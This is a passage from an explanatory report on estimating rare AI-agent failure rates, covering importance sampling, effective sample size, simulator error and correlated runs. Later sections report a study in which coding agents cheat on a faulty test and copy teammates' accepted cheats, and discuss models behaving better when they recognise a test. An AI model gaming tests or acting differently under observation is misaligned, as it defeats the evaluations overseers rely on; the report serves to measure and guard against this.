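Most of the 319 test events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues chose token events because they could work out the true probabilities without waiting for the token to appear. At every position in an ordinary run, the model gives the probability that the token comes next. The sum of these probabilities up to the token's first appearance, averaged over many runs, is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. About a million runs gave the probability of a four-in-a-billion event to within 0.74%.

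The same method works in the three-state example if the analyst knows the chance of the fatal transition. The analyst scores each near-miss as 0.0001, the chance that it turns fatal, instead of counting failures. A thousand episodes then give the risk to within about 3%, compared with 10% from counting failures over a million episodes.

The table shows how many runs of GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, it took to get an estimate within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repetitions. The last column also counts training the copy.

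| Event | Probability | Ordinary runs | Weighted runs | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in a text of 50 | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, in a text of 10 | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, in a text of 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in order, in a text of 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 256 | None (more than twice as slow) |

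The first row is based on ten events, and the saving was more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy the researchers show. This cuts the time from 25 days to about 37 minutes.

The reduction in runs is smaller for three tokens partly because those events are more common, so ordinary sampling needs fewer runs. They were also harder to estimate. A single token in a text of 10 took only about 350 weighted runs, even though that event was much rarer. Tokens in any order are the hardest because the copy has to cover every order.

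Model size may also matter. For single tokens in a 10-token text, Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion parameters, needed 1,445 weighted runs, about four times as many as GPT-2. Limiting the copy to a single steering vector gave smaller savings. Another method, which repeatedly rewrites the ends of sampled texts, found no examples of the three test events rarer than one in 100,000, despite a somewhat larger computing budget.

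### How far this is from a long agent run

| Study | Source of rarity | Largest model | What counts as the event | Rarest probability with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | 4 layers | One next token | 1 in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | 4 layers | One next token | 1 in a billion |
| Angell and colleagues | Sampling | 14 billion parameters | A judge flags one answer | 1 in 10,000 |
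| Yang and colleagues | Sampling | 2.6 billion parameters | Mostly tokens in a text of 10 to 50 | 1 in a billion |

None of these studies tested a tool-using agent or a frontier model. Steering a model or training an altered copy also requires access to its parameters, which only the developer has for most frontier models.

In principle, importance sampling extends directly to agents. For a conversation, Angell and colleagues give the weight as the product of the ratios for all of the model's turns. The user's replies cancel as long as the same simulated user responds to both models, and tool results would cancel too. The weight still has to include the model's written reasoning, because the proposal changes that as well.

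Long runs are a problem because the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and an agent can easily write 100,000 tokens in a long task. If the squared ratio averaged 1.01 per token, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-step run, the weight's average square would reach about 10⁴³² after that many tokens. A usable proposal would have to keep the original probabilities for nearly every token and change them only for the few that determine whether the run fails.

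A tester could save the agent's context just before risky decisions, such as when it first has access to a database, and estimate only what it does next. Like any estimate from short runs, this works only if the saved contexts include the kind that leads to failure.

Checking an estimate is as hard as making one. Measuring a one-in-a-billion failure rate to within 10% takes 100 billion ordinary runs, which would cost a billion dollars even at one cent each. Yang and colleagues' method of adding up next-token probabilities would work for an agent if the failure were one exact command, but an agent can delete a database with many different commands, or write a script that deletes it later.

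Estimating the probability of failure also requires a definition of failure. ARC points out that one can define almost any behaviour precisely by fixing a judge model and a question, such as whether a piece of code contains bugs. The estimate then measures how often the judge outputs yes, which can differ from how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose an agent fails in one run in a million, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. About 99% of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and even a perfect sampling method would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. The estimate can also be too low, since a capable agent might do harm that the judge doesn't detect.

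## Checking a risk estimate before relying on it

The margin of error on a sampled estimate covers only random variation from sampling. It doesn't account for failures the sampling never reached, mistakes in the simulator, correlation between runs, or differences between the test and the deployment. Any of these can cause an error larger than the margin.

### A missed kind of failure

Suppose the system in the three-state example can also jump straight from normal to failed, without a near-miss first, with a probability of three in ten million per step. Over a 1,000-step episode, these jumps add about 0.0003 to the original risk of 0.0001, so they account for three quarters of the new total of 0.0004.

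The simulator includes the sudden jumps, but the analyst doesn't know about them and reuses the earlier importance-sampling proposal. That proposal raises the chance that a near-miss ends in failure to 0.1 but doesn't change the probability of any other cause of failure. As a result, about 75% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no jump. Batches without a jump give an estimate of about 0.0001 with a reported relative error of about 10%, although the true risk is four times the estimate.

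Most of the other batches contain exactly one jump, which has a weight of about 1, compared with 0.001 for the other failures. This raises the estimate to about 0.0011 and the reported error to about 90%. The method is unbiased, but no single batch gives an estimate near 0.0004.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove that a small estimated variance is never enough to show that an estimate has converged. For any threshold, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the problem, even though some problems need far more samples to converge. The sample size in the proof is impractically large (about 10³⁰³ for a threshold of 0.1), but they also show a simulation of ordinary size in which the estimated error is misleading.

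### Effective sample size

Analysts often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, the number of runs from the original process that would give an equally precise estimate. They can rarely calculate it exactly, so they use an approximation based on the weights:

effective sample size ≈ (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all N weights are equal, this gives N. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it gives about 1.

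A batch of 1,000 episodes without a sudden jump has a high effective sample size, about 900, even though its estimate leaves out three quarters of the risk. The effective sample size depends only on the weights of the sampled episodes, so a failure that never appeared in them cannot affect it.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the approximation also ignores the quantity being estimated. A thousand ordinary episodes each have a weight of 1, so their effective sample size is 1,000 even if none of them fails. Elvira et al. suggest multiplying each weight by the quantity of interest, which here means counting only the failing runs. This is an improvement, but it would still give an effective sample size of about 94 out of 95 in the example.

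Effective sample size may fall only slightly when the samples miss most of the target distribution. In *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, Mousavi and Elvira (2026) sampled a distribution with five separate peaks. With one proposal on each peak, the effective sample size was 79% of the actual number of samples. With all five proposals on the same peak, it was still 73%.

Another recommended check is to count how many proposals are effectively distinct, which gave 5.0 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. This count detects duplicated proposals but doesn't show how many peaks exist. In another test, 50 proposals that started on one peak and then adapted ended with a count of 4.5, but had reached only 3.6 of the five peaks on average. Moving 40% of the proposals whenever the count fell below 2.5 raised coverage to 4.9 peaks.

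The average of all the weights, which should be close to 1, can reveal that the samples missed part of the distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case where a single point holds just over half of the probability. Until a sample lands on that point, every weight is 0.5, so the effective sample size looks perfect, but the average shows that half of the probability is missing. This check is useless for rare failures. In the two-mode example, the missing 0.0003 would lower the average to 0.9997, which is too small a change to detect because the average varies randomly by about 0.01.

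### Searching for what the sampling missed

Several proposal distributions, each built around a different kind of failure, cover more kinds of failure than one does. Grouping the failures they find then shows which kinds are present. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this approach for a commercial self-driving truck system. Directed sampling found failures where ordinary simulation had found none, and the researchers traced groups of similar failures to specific flaws in the system's perception.

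Drawing some samples from the original process protects against a poorly chosen sampling distribution, with little loss of accuracy. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, generally uses a share of 10% to 50%. In a test on an event with a 1% chance, a 10% share raised the squared error by about a tenth and a 50% share nearly doubled it, while ordinary sampling had 36 times the squared error. But the original process seldom produces rare failures, so the sudden jumps stayed hidden. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, instead add a heavy-tailed distribution, which samples extreme disturbances more often, and gradually reduce its share.

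Some risk estimates break down visibly, returning zero or an invalid number. Lorek and colleagues ran each test 20 times. On five of seven problems, a proposal without their restriction on variance broke down this way at least 19 times. The restricted version never did, though they warn that it may still miss some kinds of failure.

Planting failures in the simulator tests the whole procedure. Someone other than the analyst adds an artificial failure of known probability, such as a rare combination of gust and slope that counts as a crash. The analyst then searches for failures and estimates the risk without knowing what was added. If the procedure finds all ten of ten planted failures, it misses at most 26% of similar failures, with 95% confidence. Real failures may be harder to find than any a person thinks to plant.

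When the true probability is known, repeated estimates show how far off a single one may be. Yang and colleagues judge their estimates of rare language-model outputs by the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile, over many repeats, of

|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|

A value of 1 means 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error.

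The more common measure, mean squared relative error, penalizes underestimates too lightly. An estimate ten times the true value adds 81 to the total and one 100 times the true value adds 9,801, but an estimate of zero adds only 1. A method that always returned zero would therefore score better than one that was exactly right 49 times out of 50 and returned ten times the true value once.

With 128 texts per estimate, Yang and colleagues' method had an average quantile log error of 1.17, a factor of about 15, on 60 GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million. In the two-mode example, the quantile log error is about 0.7, or a factor of five, even though the error calculated from most batches is 10%.

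Repeating an estimate is useful even when the true risk is unknown. Three repeats of the two-mode estimate would all be close to 0.0001 about 43% of the time, but ten would include at least one sudden jump 94% of the time. However, the repeats will all give similar wrong answers if the proposal almost never produces one type of failure, as happened with the pendulum proposal that found only one direction of fall.

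### Errors in the simulator

Simulated runs can only measure the risk of the simulated system. In the original three-state example, an error of 0.0001 in the chance of the fatal transition can halve the estimate, and no number of simulated runs will reveal the error. Errors also multiply when failure takes several rare events in a row. If it takes five, and each is really 20% more likely than in the simulator, the true risk is about 2.5 times the estimate.

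A small error in the simulated size of a disturbance can cause a large error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose a simulated robot falls when a zero-mean Gaussian gust exceeds five standard deviations. If the standard deviation of real gusts is 10% larger, gusts above that same threshold are almost ten times as common as in the simulation.

The analyst can show this uncertainty by repeating the calculation with different inputs. Suppose engineers deliberately caused 50,000 near-misses on a test rig and saw five failures. Their best estimate of the fatal transition's probability is 0.0001, with a 95% interval from 0.000032 to 0.00023. The chance of failure in a deployment of 10 million steps is then 63%, with a range from 28% to 90%. That range would remain even if the simulation had no sampling error. With importance sampling, the analyst doesn't need a new simulation for each input. As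 Hesterberg notes, one set of runs can serve for many target distributions, so the analyst only has to recalculate the weights.

An event that never happened in the tests still needs a probability above zero. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After x failures in n trials, the estimate is (x + 1)/(n + 2). For the developer who saw 5,000 near-misses without a failure, this formula would give 0.0002, twice the true value. With few trials, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption, and 50 near-misses without a failure would give about 2%.

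Engineers can most easily compare a simulator with the real system on common events. A million steps on the real system, which would take just over a day at ten steps a second, would contain about a thousand near-misses. That is enough to check how often near-misses occur, but the fatal transition would remain almost unchecked.

### Runs that fail together

The 3/n limit for clean tests and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* both assume that runs are independent. But copies of one model can share a flaw, like the fleet of cars with a faulty update. Suppose a million copies have a one in a million chance each day of all failing at once. They average one failure a day, the same as a million independent agents each with that risk, but on almost every day none of the copies fail. Testing the copies for a day therefore provides only one trial of the shared flaw, though it provides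 a million trials of independent failures.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade tailoring code to the tests, and agents could report the fault instead. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

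Part of that gap may come from differences between the problems. On one problem, cheating reached 30% after three further rounds when honest agents posted no warnings, while on another, all 3,055 submissions followed the rules. But a controlled comparison shows that agents copy cheating. When the record of teammates' work contained one cheat marked as accepted, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its GPT-5.6 Terra.

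A tester who used only the second of those network problems, and treated the 3,055 submissions as independent, would conclude with 95% confidence that agents cheat less than 0.1% of the time, even though the tester had tried only one problem.

Spreading also increases the expected number of failures. If each failure causes 0.9 others on average, the expected number rises tenfold, although the chance of at least one failure stays the same. If each failure causes more than one other on average, a single failure can spread through much of the network.

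When runs come in groups of m, and any two runs in a group have a correlation of ρ, n runs give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 256 and a correlation of 0.1, a million runs give about as much information as 38,000 independent ones. It is safest to treat each whole network as one run, and to vary what its agents share, such as the problem, the instructions and the date.

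### When the deployment differs from the test

Even a precise estimate may describe the wrong conditions. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, so testing agents one at a time would miss most of the problem. Small changes to the instructions also mattered. Among agents working alone with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

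An estimate for one policy may not apply to its replacement. One accepted cheat led 96% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna to cheat, while all 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test. A small chance of a bad update can account for most of the risk. Suppose the tested version fails once in a million runs, and the next update has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that causes one failure in 1,000. The average risk after the update is then about 11 failures in a million runs, 10 of them from the possible flaw.

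Opponents adapt to the policy. Drivers who learn that a driverless car always gives way may cut in front of it more often than drivers in the test data did. An attacker can keep trying until a model fails and then reuse whatever worked. The estimate therefore has to account for how many attempts an attacker can make and what the attacker can learn from them.

A language model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of test runs and never fails in those, the measured failure rate is a tenth of the deployment rate, and the upper limit on the deployment rate from n clean runs rises from 3/n to 30/n. If it recognises every test, clean runs provide no evidence about the deployment rate. Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because it still estimates the failure rate in the test setting.

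Models may be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, since an unguarded production database with an obvious reason to delete it looks artificial. Testers can make this less likely by replaying real tasks and removing signs of a staged setting. They can also compare failure rates between runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test and runs where it doesn't. A large difference is a warning, but finding none is only weak reassurance because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

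### Choosing a method and reporting the result

| Method | When to use it | How it is most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | There is a real attacker, or only the range of disturbances is known | It ignores events outside the range and can greatly overstate the risk inside it |
| Certificate | A decision needs a proven limit, and the system has few variables | The limit is far above the true risk, or the model omits a transition |
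| Model computation | The analyst can list the states, or short runs cover them | The recorded state omits something that affects risk, such as wear |
| Ordinary runs | Failures are common enough to observe, or a limit of 3/n is low enough | The runs are linked or unlike the deployment |
| Importance sampling | The analyst can alter random events and knows their original probabilities | The proposal overlooks a kind of failure |
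| Splitting | Failures build up gradually, and the simulator can copy runs | The score undervalues one route to failure |

Ordinary runs are a useful check on any of the other methods. If importance sampling gives a risk of one in a million, but 100,000 ordinary runs contain two failures, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. If it were right, the chance of seeing two or more failures would be about 0.5%.

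A risk report should state:

- what counts as a failure, over what horizon, and for how many copies of the system
- which version of the policy the testers used, and in what conditions
- the estimate and its sampling error, with a separate range for uncertain inputs to the simulator
- how many failures of each kind the runs contained, and how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight
- how widely repeated estimates varied, and whether the method found planted events
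- how many independent groups the runs came from
- how the deployment will differ from the test, including any signs that the model recognised the test
- which changes to the policy or its surroundings would make a new estimate necessary
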